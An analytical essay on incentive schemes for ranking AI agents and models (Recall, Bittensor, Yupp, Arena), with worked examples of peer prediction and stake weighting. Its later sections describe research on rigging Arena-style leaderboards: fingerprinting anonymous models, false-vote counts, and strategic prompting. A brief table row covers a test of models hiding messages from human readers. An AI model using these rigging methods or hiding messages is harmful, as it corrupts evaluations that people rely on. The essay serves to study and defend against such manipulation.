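Waiting until the third day earns a user more only if the information gained raises the expected return per effective unit more than fourfold. Suppose ten agents have equal boost and equal chances of winning, and a user learns on the third day which one will win. Each effective unit on that agent earns five times the average, because the agent has a tenth of the boost and its backers get half the pool. The user gets only a quarter of the first-day boost, so the reward is 1.25 times what a random guess on the first day would have earned on average. If the user learned the winner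 on the fourth day, the reward would be only 0.625 times that average.

More generally, if the winner has a share s of the effective boost, each unit on it earns 0.5/s times the average. This multiple is above four only if s is below 12.5%. Someone who knows on the third day that the favourite will win, and sees that it already has 30% of the boost, would have done better to guess on the first day.

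The rule also tilts the totals toward users' early judgments. If users placed the same amount of boost on each of seven days, the first day's boost would carry about half of the total weight, and the first two days' about three-quarters. This makes early mistakes hard to correct with later information. If users placed 5,000 units on the wrong agent on the first day, better-informed users would have to place more than 20,000 on the right one on the third day to outweigh them.

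The best argument for decay is that it discourages copying. Without it, a user could wait until the last minute, divide their boost in the same proportions as everyone else's, and collect an average reward. If boosting stayed open during a contest, people could back whichever agent was ahead. This would take prizes from people who had researched the agents and give them less reason to do so. Halving the value of boost each day reduces the reward for both strategies.

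The decay discourages copying, but it equally penalises people who wait so they can test the agents. A slower decay would be a better compromise. At a rate of 0.9, boost on the third day would keep 81% of its value, and waiting would pay if new information raised the expected return by about a quarter. Recall could also hide the totals until boosting closed. This would prevent people from copying them, and it wouldn't penalise anyone for taking time to learn.

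### Should stakes make a ranking more certain?

Besides determining who gets a prize, Boost affects how Recall Rank, the system that produces Recall's rankings, scores agents. For each skill, the system gives an agent a performance score and a certainty score, which Recall defines as how good the agent is and how sure the system is of that assessment. Only contest results change the performance score. Certainty rises with contests and stake, and falls when an agent stops competing or loses stake. Recall says the community's signal supplements performance data and can "never override" it.

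Running more contests should make the estimate of an agent's performance more certain, because it reduces noise. When well-informed people stake tokens on an agent, the estimate should rise, because they are expressing an opinion that the agent is good. Their stake should make the estimate more certain only to the extent that their past opinions have proved accurate.

Under Recall's rule, stake instead raises the certainty of an agent's performance estimate without changing the estimate. Suppose an agent has a poor record, but backers who have seen its new version expect it to do much better. Their stake is evidence against the old estimate, so it ought to lower the certainty of that estimate, but the rule raises it. Stakers who think an agent is worse than its record can express that view only by backing another agent.

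Stake can also change the order of two agents without changing their performance scores. Imagine a ranking that orders agents by the bottom of their likely range, a common way to penalise uncertainty. Agent X has a score of 1,500 ± 100, and agent Y has 1,520 ± 200. X ranks first, because the bottom of its range is 1,400 and the bottom of Y's is 1,320. If new stake halves Y's uncertainty, the bottom of Y's range rises to 1,420 and Y overtakes X, although neither has competed again. Recall's introduction to the ranking doesn't give a formula, but Recall explained in the AgentRank design that more stake would raise an agent's certainty, which would raise its score and rewards. Higher scores may then attract more stake.

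Stake may be useful when an agent is new and has no record. Backers may have tried the agent or know its developer's earlier work, and Recall hopes their support will help promising newcomers get noticed sooner. A ranking could do that by showing stake in a separate column. Stake adds certainty only if, among agents with the same number of contests, those with more stake have later results closer to their predicted scores. Recall could test this before counting stake as certainty.

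### Recall Predict

The best evidence on how well Recall's users forecast comes from a game about models instead of agents. In August 2025, Recall ran Recall Predict, in which people forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5 would perform before they could see its results. Players didn't stake anything, but their forecasts were later checked against test results.

Recall's co-founder, posting as andrewxhill (2025), invited people in *Show HN* to propose skills, write test questions with a way of grading them, and forecast the scores. In each forecast, a player chose whether GPT-5 or one of 50 other models would do better at one of eight skills. Recall planned to keep the questions secret until GPT-5 came out, a sensible defence against leaked answers. It would then publish them with a checksum, a short code that would expose any later change to the text.

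Michael Sena of Recall, posting as msena, promised players rewards for their "contributions to the benchmark". The RECALL token did not exist yet, so Recall gave out points called fragments, and Trend Hunter's *Recall's Surge Boosts AI Agent Competition Participation* lists predicting outcomes among the ways to earn them. Recall later gave free tokens to the 250,000 users with the most points. Dataliquidity's *Recall Surge* announced that the programme would also reward social activity, such as talking about Recall online. If players earned points for every forecast, right or wrong, they had more reason to make many forecasts than to make good ones.

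According to Recall's *Model Arena* (2025), 158,175 people made 7.8 million forecasts, and 65.9% of the forecasts were correct. Recall concludes that people were "more right than wrong", but GPT-5 won 65.8% of the pairings, so a player who always chose GPT-5 would have done about as well without knowing anything about the other models or the skills.

The forecasts did contain some information about where GPT-5 was weak. Players chose GPT-5 72.4% of the time. If Recall's three percentages all describe the same set of forecasts, players were right about 72% of the time when they chose GPT-5 and about 50% of the time when they chose its rival, even though rivals won only 34% of all pairings. But with a success rate of about 50%, choosing the rival was no more accurate than choosing GPT-5 would have been in the same pairings.

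Accuracy varied widely between skills:

| Skill | What a high score meant | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical conformity | The model kept to its ethical boundaries | 82.1% |
| Harm avoidance | The model refused to help with harmful acts | 79.3% |
| No em dashes | The model obeyed an instruction to avoid em dashes | 72.3% |
| Deceptive communication | The model hid messages from human readers when told to | At most 52% |
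| All eight skills | | 65.9% |

Recall suggests that the crowd was better at judging ethics and safety than technical skills. But its high accuracy there may show only that GPT-5 won most of those pairings, since a crowd that usually picks GPT-5 will look accurate wherever GPT-5 does well. To test for real insight, Recall would have to compare the crowd's accuracy on each skill with GPT-5's win rate on that skill.

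The crowd misjudged deception most badly. Players expected GPT-5 to be the more deceptive model in 72% of pairings, but it was in only 24.4%. Even if they had picked GPT-5 in every pairing where it was more deceptive, their accuracy would have been only 52.4%. If their choices had been unrelated to the results, it would have been about 39%, worse than tossing a coin. Combining the forecasts wouldn't have helped, because a majority vote would probably have picked GPT-5 in most pairings and so been wrong in most of them.

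People may have misunderstood the test, which is a simpler explanation than the one Recall raises, that they were afraid of advanced AI. To forecast the outcome of a contest, people also have to forecast what its organiser will measure. Recall's documentation describes the skill as the ability to "embed or detect secret messages", and a player who read it that way could reasonably expect a newer model to be better at it. But the results article describes a test of whether models would hide messages when instructed, which a model can fail by refusing.

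Another question in the article is whether the 45,576 people who went against the crowd on deception were lucky or understood something. They were right in 76.6% of those forecasts. GPT-5 lost 75.6% of its deception pairings, so anyone who always chose its rival would have been right about as often. These people were right about GPT-5 in general, but the figure doesn't show that they could tell one rival from another.

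Recall also found that 35.3% of players had a perfect record in at least one skill. A typical player made about 49 forecasts across eight skills, or only about six per skill. Someone with a 65.9% chance of being right each time would get all six right in a given skill about 8% of the time. They would have a perfect record in at least one of the eight skills about half the time, so special insight isn't needed to explain the 35.3%.

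The size of the crowd is uncertain too. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future* gives a different number of participants, 158,175, in its text. Fuul's *How Recall transformed its community from points to long term stakers*, by the company that helped distribute the tokens, reports that bots probably produced a significant part of the activity in Recall's points programme. Some forecasts may also have been made after GPT-5 became available, which was on 7 August according to Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). On 27 August Eren put the total at around 5.88 million forecasts. If that count was up to date, nearly two million came from people who could already have tried GPT-5.

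Optimism about one model doesn't show that crowds usually overrate new ones. Predict also can't show whether stakes would have improved the forecasts, because nobody staked anything. Recall could learn more from its own contests by checking whether boost predicted the final order better than the agents' earlier results did.

### What Recall runs now

In April 2026 Recall's documentation still listed all ten skill markets as live, but it had contest guides only for simulated trading and for live trading with borrowed money. According to the press release *Recall Announces Launch of ERC-20 Token on Base October 15*, published in The Defiant, the first token markets were limited to trading agents. The documentation described only the basic boost system. Two-sided positions, which would let users bet against agents, were still planned.

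Far fewer people seem to have held the token than the 1.4 million users Recall advertised. CoinMarketCap's *Recall price* listed about 29,700 holders in spring 2026. This is a rough guide to the number of possible stakers, since an exchange can hold many customers' tokens in one wallet.

According to a CoinGecko headline from the second half of 2026, the Recall Foundation is winding down and permanently destroying (burning) 35.86% of the token supply. The token was then worth about 2.2 cents, 97.3% below its peak. It is unclear from the headline whether anyone will keep running the contests. If someone does, a million units of boost in every contest would cost about $22,000 at that price, and the buyer could sell the tokens after a month.

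## Rewarding votes when nothing settles who was right

Writing contests are decided by opinion, unlike trading contests, which produce a number that shows which backers were right. In Recall's "authentic writing" example, human evaluators pick the winning agent. Their verdict decides which backers were right, but no later fact shows whether the evaluators judged well. The rewards in the example go to the best agents and their backers, so evaluators have no financial reason to read carefully.

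A platform that wants to reward good judgement in such a market has little to compare a vote with except other votes.

### Paying voters to agree

The simplest scheme pays voters when their choice matches another voter's, or the majority's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) uses the term "output agreement" for the version that compares a voter with one other voter. The scheme needs no answer key, and it rewards careful reading as long as the other voters also read carefully.

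Imagine that voters compare two texts at a time. In every pair, 90% of careful readers prefer the same text, and in three pairs out of four that text is the longer one. Two careful readers then agree 82% of the time, and a careful reader chooses the longer text 70% of the time. A lazy voter reads nothing and always chooses the longer text. If a match pays 10 tokens, the first voter earns on average:

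| | Second voter reads | Second voter picks the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| First voter reads | 8.2 | 7 |
| First voter picks the longer text | 7 | 10 |

Careful reading is an equilibrium, meaning that neither voter can gain by changing strategy alone. A voter who stops reading drops from 8.2 tokens to 7. But always choosing the longer text is also an equilibrium, and it earns more tokens. If the effort of reading is worth more than 1.2 tokens per pair, careful reading stops being an equilibrium and only choosing the longer text remains one.

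Even if each vote is compared with the majority of a large crowd, voters still earn the most when everyone is lazy. Among careful readers, a careful vote would earn 9 tokens and a lazy one 7.5, but in a crowd of lazy voters, each would earn the full 10.

Paying voters for agreement also penalises unusual taste. If the longer text were the favourite in 19 pairs out of 20, a reader who preferred the shorter one would expect only about 36% of the others to agree. That reader would earn more by voting for the text they liked less. This is a serious flaw in a market that Alice created because writers were tired of generic text. Because each voter's reward depends on how the others vote, the market is also open to bribery by outsiders.

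### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a repair in 2005. Their method, peer prediction, treats each vote as evidence about how someone else will vote, and pays for the quality of that evidence. It works in four steps:

1. The platform works out in advance how often voters with each opinion agree with one another.
2. A voter chooses a text.
3. The platform turns that choice into a forecast of a second voter's choice.
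4. The platform pays the first voter according to how well the forecast matches what the second voter does.

The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, one under which an accurate forecast earns the most on average. A simple rule of this kind is:

payment = 10 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

Here p is the probability that the forecast gave to the second voter's actual choice. In the original example, where the longer text is the favourite in three pairs out of four, the payments are:

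| First voter's choice | Forecast that the second voter picks the longer text | Payment if the second voter picks the longer text | Payment if the second voter picks the shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | 87% | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Shorter text | 30% | 5.1 | 9.1 |

A reader who prefers the shorter text expects to earn 7.9 tokens by voting honestly and 4.6 by voting for the longer one. A reader who prefers the longer text expects to earn 8.9 tokens by voting honestly and 5.6 by voting for the shorter one.

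The method also rewards readers with unusual taste for voting honestly. When the longer text is the favourite in 19 pairs out of 20, a reader who prefers the shorter one earns about 7.7 tokens for voting for it and 7.1 for voting with the majority. An unusual vote still leads to a forecast that the second voter will probably pick the popular text, so the first voter doesn't lose much when that happens.

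Voters still earn the most by following the lazy rule. In the original example, they get 9.8 tokens each if they all choose the longer text, while careful readers average 8.6. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later modification that makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium, but the platform must still know how opinions vary before anyone votes. Alice could estimate that from past votes, but if those voters had been choosing the longer text without reading, her estimate would reflect that habit.

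### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the voters. Each voter answers two questions: which text they prefer, and what share of the others will choose each text. An answer then earns a high score if it is more common than voters predicted:

answer score = log(actual share of votes / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting the result back into a share. Voters receive a second score for accurate predictions.

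The idea relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the example, readers who prefer the shorter text predict that 70% of the others will choose it, while readers who prefer the longer text predict that 13% will. Suppose 90% of voters prefer the shorter text. The geometric average of the predictions for it is then about 59%, so those who chose it score log(90/59), or about +0.42. The average for the longer text is about 33% and only 10% choose it, so its supporters score about −1.21. Before the count, a reader can't know which text will be more popular than predicted, but their own preference is the best clue they have.

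If all voters choose the longer text and predict that everyone else will, that choice is exactly as common as predicted, so the score is log(1), or zero. Careful readers average about +0.13 across all pairs. The prediction score reduces that, but their total stays above zero if the prediction score has less weight than the answer score.

Prelec's method doesn't require the platform to know the pattern of opinions, but it assumes that the crowd is large and that voters start with the same beliefs about how tastes vary. The second assumption is doubtful for Arena, whose voters come from many countries with different habits. The extra question would also make each vote slower, and few voters would understand how their answers affected their pay.

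### Correlated agreement

A platform with many pairs to judge can detect a lazy rule without asking for predictions. The correlated-agreement mechanism rewards two voters for matching on the same pair, but subtracts a penalty if their votes also match on two different pairs. With only two possible answers, it works as follows:

1. Both voters judge one pair in common, and each also judges another pair that the other doesn't see.
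2. They earn 10 tokens if they agree on the common pair.
3. They lose 10 tokens if the first voter's choice on one separate pair matches the second voter's choice on the other.

Two careful readers agree on the same pair 82% of the time. When they vote on unrelated pairs, both choose the longer text 49% of the time and both choose the shorter 9% of the time, so their votes match 58% of the time by chance. At 10 tokens per match, they earn 8.2 − 5.8 = 2.4 tokens on average. Voters who always choose the longer text match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

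*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) proved that under this mechanism no shared strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that skips the effort of judging pays less. The tasks have to be similar and independent. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the platform also needs to know which answers tend to occur together, though not how often. Another version of the mechanism estimates this from many votes, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

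However, the guarantee can fail because of how the platform labels the answers. The calculation above recorded each vote as "longer" or "shorter", but Arena's voters choose between left and right. If the longer text appears on either side at random, lazy voters still agree on every common pair, but their votes on different pairs match only half the time. Lazy voters now earn 10 − 5 = 5 tokens, while careful readers earn 8.2 − 5 = 3.2. The proof assumes that voters can observe only their judgement of the text, but they can also observe its length with almost no effort.

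Alice could relabel the answers by length, but voters could then go by headings or bold text instead. Bayesian truth serum partly protects against such habits, because voters who know about a habit will predict its effect on each pair.

### What happened when people played for money

Gao and colleagues (2014) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They explained the rules and showed the workers the possible earnings. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more.

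A second group received fixed payments and told the truth more often. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that the workers only had to report a signal they had already received, which took almost no effort, and that nobody had told them honesty was also an equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction payments can make people lie when they would otherwise have been honest, but not whether the payments would make an evaluator read a long text more carefully.

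A 2020 trial tested peer-prediction payments for long-term forecasts, including a scheme that combined correlated agreement with ordinary scoring. It found no convincing benefit, and the average error in every group of Mechanical Turk workers was higher than random guessing would have produced. The high error reflects the difficulty of the questions, or the workers' effort, more than the payments.

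On this evidence, Alice would do better to pay evaluators a fixed fee than to pay them for agreeing.

### When the token's value is the reward

Crypto platforms often use a less direct incentive. Voters own the platform's token, which is supposed to rise in value if the rankings are good, and those with more tokens get more weight because they have more to lose. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2019) models this argument mathematically.

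In the model, a product has an unknown quality. Everyone starts with the same rough expectation of it, and each voter also sees a private clue, which may be more or less reliable. Voters submit a numerical rating, and the platform calculates:

estimate = Σᵢ (voter i's share of the tokens × voter i's rating)

The closer the estimate is to the true quality, the more the tokens are worth. Nobody gets a separate payment for voting.

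Weighting votes by tokens gives voters a reason to misreport, even when they all want an accurate estimate. Suppose agents' essays usually deserve 5 out of 10, and two voters each receive a clue that is as reliable as that expectation. A voter whose clue points to 7 thinks the essay deserves about 6. But a voter with 20% of the tokens should report 8.3 to make up for their small weight, and one with 80% should report 5.8 to avoid having too much influence. Customers who read the individual ratings would see exaggerated scores.

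If all the voters make these adjustments, the platform gets the best estimate that their combined information allows. It would get the same estimate with equal weights, so token weighting doesn't improve it. To make the adjustments, voters must know everyone's holdings and how reliable everyone's clues are, which is a lot to expect of a crowd. If even one voter reports an honest opinion instead, the estimate is worse than the best possible one.

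If all the voters are honest and equally well informed, equal weights are always at least as good as token weights, and their advantage grows as token ownership becomes more unequal. Token weights can do better if the better-informed people own more. In one of Tsoukalas and Falk's examples, with two voters, token weights do better only when the better-informed voter owns between 50% and about 88% of the tokens. Above that, the other voter's information counts for too little. Averaged over all possible divisions of the tokens, equal weights make the shortfall in accuracy about a third smaller. But real ownership isn't random, and if people earned their tokens by judging well, token weights would do better than they do in this average.

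The model supports one part of the platforms' argument. Of two equally well-informed voters, the one with more tokens works harder to improve their information. They do so because they receive more of the gain when the tokens rise in value, not because their votes count for more, so a platform could give everyone an equal vote and keep the effect. Total effort is still too low because, as with Recall's stakers, each holder gets only a small share of the benefit of their own research.

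These results apply best to ratings on a scale. Voters who can only pick one of two texts can't exaggerate, so the pressure to misreport would take a different form. The model also assumes that accuracy determines the token's value and that voters have no other interest in the outcome. Both assumptions favour the platforms, since a token's price can fall for many reasons and some voters may own the agents they are rating.

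### How Bittensor pays for agreement

Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own token, TAO, pays for agreement on a large scale. It consists of many "subnets", each a separate market for one AI service, such as translation. Suppliers called miners run the AI systems, and validators score their work. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner.

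Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the network then finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support, and cuts every score above it down to that level. The table shows the effect on one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for the miner | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 35% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
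| C | 25% | 0.30 | 0.12 |

B and C together hold 60% of the stake and both give the miner at least 0.12, so 0.12 is the limit. Clipping scores to this limit lowers the miner's stake-weighted score from 0.157 to 0.112. C also earns less, because a validator's pay depends on its stake and its clipped scores. At the full penalty, C earns nothing for the 0.18 of its score above the limit.

Clipping is a sensible defence against a minority that overrates its own miners. Bittensor states that it works only if honest validators hold most of the stake. Clipping also treats a good judge who disagrees with the majority the same as a cheat. C may be the miner's accomplice or the only validator to notice that the miner has just improved.

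To reward early discovery, Bittensor lets validators build up a claim on a miner's future earnings over many rounds. But if the majority still gives a new miner zero, clipping cuts the score C gave that miner to zero, and at the full penalty C builds no claim. C gains from being early only once enough other validators agree.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Within subnets, validators' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.80 to 0.95) than with their agreement with the consensus (about 0.50). Lui and Sun, who work at the rival company FLock.io, conclude that the system rewards wealth more than quality.

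That conclusion goes too far. Bittensor pays validators in proportion to stake by design, just as a bank pays more interest on a larger deposit. Reward per staked token would better test the incentive to judge well. Even a perfect correlation between agreement and pay wouldn't show that validators chose the best miners, because validators can agree on bad ones. The ownership data are more worrying, because the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the typical subnet, so the "consensus" could be the opinion of a few large holders. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so these figures may no longer hold.

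### Copying the consensus

A validator can match the consensus without judging anything. The scores are public, so a copier can calculate the stake-weighted median and submit it. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers did this and earned more per token than any single honest validator. Copiers have an advantage because they submit almost exactly the consensus and avoid the cost of evaluation, while honest validators disagree slightly with one another and lose some reward to clipping.

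Taostats' *Weight Copying* gives another reason to copy. Some miners ignore requests from validators with little stake, so a new validator can't evaluate those miners properly. The new validator needs good returns to attract stake from other token holders, and copying is the easiest way to get them.

Bittensor's main defence is to hide new scores for a time, so that copiers have only old ones to copy. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested this on about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake to each subnet and hid the scores for up to 22.8 hours. The copier's return per token fell below the median validator's on 20 subnets but stayed above it on the other ten.

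Even on the 20 subnets, the defence had a limited effect. On five of them, copiers still earned about 95% of the median return, and the comparison leaves out what honest validators spend on evaluation. A copier that quit could hand its tokens to an honest validator and pay the usual 18% fee, so it would earn more by quitting only if copying returned less than 82% of the median. Returns from copying didn't fall that low on any of the 30 subnets.

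Hiding scores works only if the miners' relative quality changes. If the same translation service is best every week, last week's scores are still nearly right. Subnet owners also have to turn the feature on; Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* listed it as off by default in August 2026. A loophole in earlier versions let validators look at others' scores before deciding whether to reveal their own, but the network now reveals all scores automatically.

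A second defence, "liquid alpha", changes how quickly validators build up claims on different miners. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) simulated it with three validators and four miners. When one miner's quality changed sharply, the copier's share of the rewards fell from 0.0071 to 0.0053, a reduction of about 25%, though Opentensor reports it as 33%. When the change was small, the share fell by 6%, and after eight rounds liquid alpha began to help the copier. In a test on real data, liquid alpha shortened the hiding period needed on eight subnets, by about half in the best cases.

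In August 2025 the staking company TrustedStake said the gap in returns between copiers and other validators had become "negligible", according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. The company was promoting its own service, which avoids copiers. Even if it was right, copying would still be more profitable, because honest validators have to pay for evaluation.

Opentensor suggested replacing payment for consensus with peer prediction or correlated agreement for services such as image generation and summarising, where no true score ever appears. Bittensor's August 2026 documentation still describes payment by consensus. Correlated agreement would remove the reward for giving every miner the same score, but it wouldn't by itself stop copying, because copied scores vary from miner to miner just as honest ones do.

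### Paying for every vote

A platform can avoid these problems by paying for votes regardless of how anyone else votes. A flat fee gives voters no reason to hide an unusual taste, but it also gives them no reason to read what they are judging. If a careful comparison takes four minutes and a careless one takes ten seconds, a voter paid one credit per vote earns 15 credits an hour by voting carefully and 360 by voting carelessly.

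Yupp, a website for comparing AI models, used a version of this scheme. Users earned credits by giving feedback on answers and spent them on further chats. Better feedback earned more credits, according to the how-to site Make Tech Easier, so the payment wasn't strictly flat. Yupp offered about 800 models and had raised $33 million. It launched in June 2025 and closed by March 2026, when it had 1.3 million users and was collecting millions of preferences a month, according to the newsletter Failory.

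TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching* quotes the founders as saying "we didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because AI models had improved so quickly. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Yupp's votes, though it does show that a platform can collect plenty of votes and still fail as a business.

Arena attracts voters without paying them. Yupp's credits may still have made each user vote more often, but comparing the two sites' vote totals can't isolate the effect of the credits, because the sites also differed in age, reputation and features. A platform could measure that effect by offering credits to a random half of its users, then comparing how often each half voted and how well their votes matched those of careful judges. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an AI arena.

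More votes can also contain less information. When two systems are close and a share r of the votes is random, n votes contain about as much information as n × (1 − r)² careful votes. A thousand votes with 10% random are therefore worth about 810 careful votes. If paying voters doubled the total to 2,000 but raised the random share to 40%, the votes would be worth only about 720.

Operator, a project that collects feedback on AI agents, proposes to pay for useful comments instead of bare votes. Its *Curation Mining* promises to reward people for novel and detailed feedback "rather than aligning with a predetermined consensus". This would favour people who look closely at an agent's work, but someone still has to decide which comments are good. The proposal also gives more weight and larger rewards to contributors with high "authority", which it measures partly from social media data, so a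 well-known person could earn more for the same comment.

Hidden tests are a simpler way to discourage carelessness. Opentensor suggests occasionally giving validators work whose quality is already known, and making the penalties large enough to offset the tests' rarity. In Alice's market, one pair in 20 could contain a text with its paragraphs shuffled. An evaluator who guesses would fail half of these tests, which averages one failure every 40 pairs. If guessing saves effort worth one token per pair, the penalty for a failure has to be more than 40 tokens. The platform would have to hold back earnings to collect that much, and careful evaluators would occasionally lose tokens through a mistake. The tests would also have to look like ordinary pairs, or evaluators would read only the pairs that looked like tests.

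## Manipulation by voters

Hidden tests can catch voters who don't read, but not those who read both texts carefully and then vote for a friend's agent. Arena's main defence against such voters is blind voting, in which the systems' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

Blind voting works well at stopping honest users from favouring a famous name. It is weak protection against dishonest users who want to help a chosen system. Hiding the names is supposed to keep them from voting for it reliably, but people and programs can often recognise a system from its answers.

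### Recognising an anonymous system

Language models have habits of wording, layout and length that can reveal which model wrote an answer. The creator of a guessing game listed on Ecosyste.ms correctly named the model behind a single answer in 13 of 20 attempts, when random guessing would have got about three right. This is only one person's result on his own game, but programs identify models more accurately than he did.

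Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), including Arena's co-founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, tested 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. For each model, they trained a simple program to tell its answers from those of the others. Half of the test answers came from the target model, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Programs that used only the length of the answers were right 63% to 78% of the time. Programs that used the words were right more than 95% of the time for most models when the researchers chose the most revealing requests.

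Fleisig and colleagues used cruder methods and had less success. When their program picked the answers most likely to come from a target model, it was right more than 80% of the time for most models with downloadable weights, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models, compared with 25% by chance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

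An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive on a real leaderboard than in a balanced test. If an arena has 129 models and picks pairs evenly, a given model appears in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A program that is wrong 5% of the time would spot about 15 of those but also raise about 49 false alarms, so most of the attacker's votes would go to the wrong models. But those mistaken votes are spread across many models, while the correct votes all help the same one.

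Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that revealing the names after each vote helps attackers learn, because they get another answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Castle sells bot protection, so it has an interest in the problem, but the point is sound. Arena could keep the names hidden, but many users probably vote partly to find out which model they preferred.

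### How many false votes it takes

Removing two well-chosen votes changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data described earlier. Manipulating the ranking as a voter is harder, because voters can't delete other people's votes or choose which models they see. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated the difficulty by adding false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard, which contained about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed that the attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and abstained when it seemed to be absent.

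| Change in the target's place | False votes | Battles the attacker had to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The researchers summarise the attack as taking roughly a thousand votes, but the number of battles is a better measure of the work involved. At one battle a minute, day and night, 45,000 battles would take a single attacker a month. A program could run many at once if nothing stopped it. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost about $440 on a site without defences, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the target. Arena already had some defences at the time.

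New models on a large leaderboard are easier to manipulate than its total number of votes suggests, because each has received few of those votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 4,000 votes against equal opponents. About 120 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points, while a model with 30,000 votes would need about 890. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows a model onto the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, and new and leading models may appear in more battles than the rest. The additional battles bring in honest votes that soon dilute the false ones, but they also give an attacker more chances to vote on the target.

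### Voting on other systems

An attacker can also raise an agent's rank by voting in battles where that agent doesn't appear. Suppose agent A is just behind agent B. A false vote for agent C over B lowers B's score, which may move A up a place. The vote also raises C's score. If A has often beaten C, its earlier wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent, so A's score rises too.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured this effect on 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. They report that hundreds of false votes can improve a model's rank. With 20,000 false votes, an attacker who voted only for the target model raised it about four places on average, and one who also cast the most helpful vote in every other battle raised it about ten. The target could gain five or six places even if it never appeared in the attacker's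 battles.

Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, so their 20,000 votes correspond to the last column of the table above and aren't directly comparable with its false votes. Their targets also started at around 92nd place, and gaining ten places there doesn't show that the same effort could move a model from 11th to first.

That experiment assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. In a more realistic one with 25 models, a trained program had to identify them and was right about 79% of the time. The average gain fell to between three and five places, depending on how much of the past voting data the attacker had. The researchers also collected answers from three models on the real Arena site, without casting any votes, and the program recognised at least 22 of every 30.

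In November 2026 Fleisig and colleagues ran similar experiments on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models, with at most 10,000 false votes. In their method, which they call strategic voting, the attacker recalculates the ranking before each vote. This could raise a model by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could gain more than ten places. A much faster rule of thumb gained up to 15 places, and it could lift 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. These results assume that the attacker identifies the models correctly.

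Ten thousand fraudulent votes is equal to a tenth of the dataset, but gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The easiest models to move up were those just below a cluster of slightly higher scores, because a small increase took them past several others at once.

The number of false votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the number of votes from a quarter of the original to double, falsifying the same percentage produced about the same gain. If this held for Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, the gain from falsifying 2% of votes would require about 185,000 false votes. Nobody has tested the pattern at close to that size. The researchers expect their results to apply more directly to Arena's code and search leaderboards, which have around 100,000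 votes each.

### Honest votes on chosen requests

An attacker can raise an agent's rank while voting honestly, by submitting more of the requests that the agent is good at. Suppose agents A and B have been compared on 10,000 requests for small-business websites, 100 of which were for sites in Hungarian. A wins 80% of the Hungarian requests and 45% of the others, so it has 4,535 wins and ranks below B. A's supporters then submit 2,000 more requests for Hungarian sites and vote honestly on every one. A wins 1,600 of them, so it now has 6,135 wins out of 12,000, or 51%, and ranks above B.

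In each of those votes, the voter honestly chose the better website. The ranking is misleading because it treats the requests as a sample of what users want, and Hungarian requests now make up 17.5% of that sample instead of 1%. Blind voting doesn't prevent this, since the supporters don't need to know which site A built. A check for dishonest voters would find none, and it would be hard to tell A's supporters from Hungarian bakers who had just started using Arena.

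Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked best and added up to 10,000 votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. With Hungarian requests, reka-core went from 33rd to 18th, and with Croatian ones, Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd. Some rankings changed after as few as 500 added votes. Grouping requests by features such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well, raising models by up to 14 places. A platform that watched only for unusual languages could therefore miss the attack.

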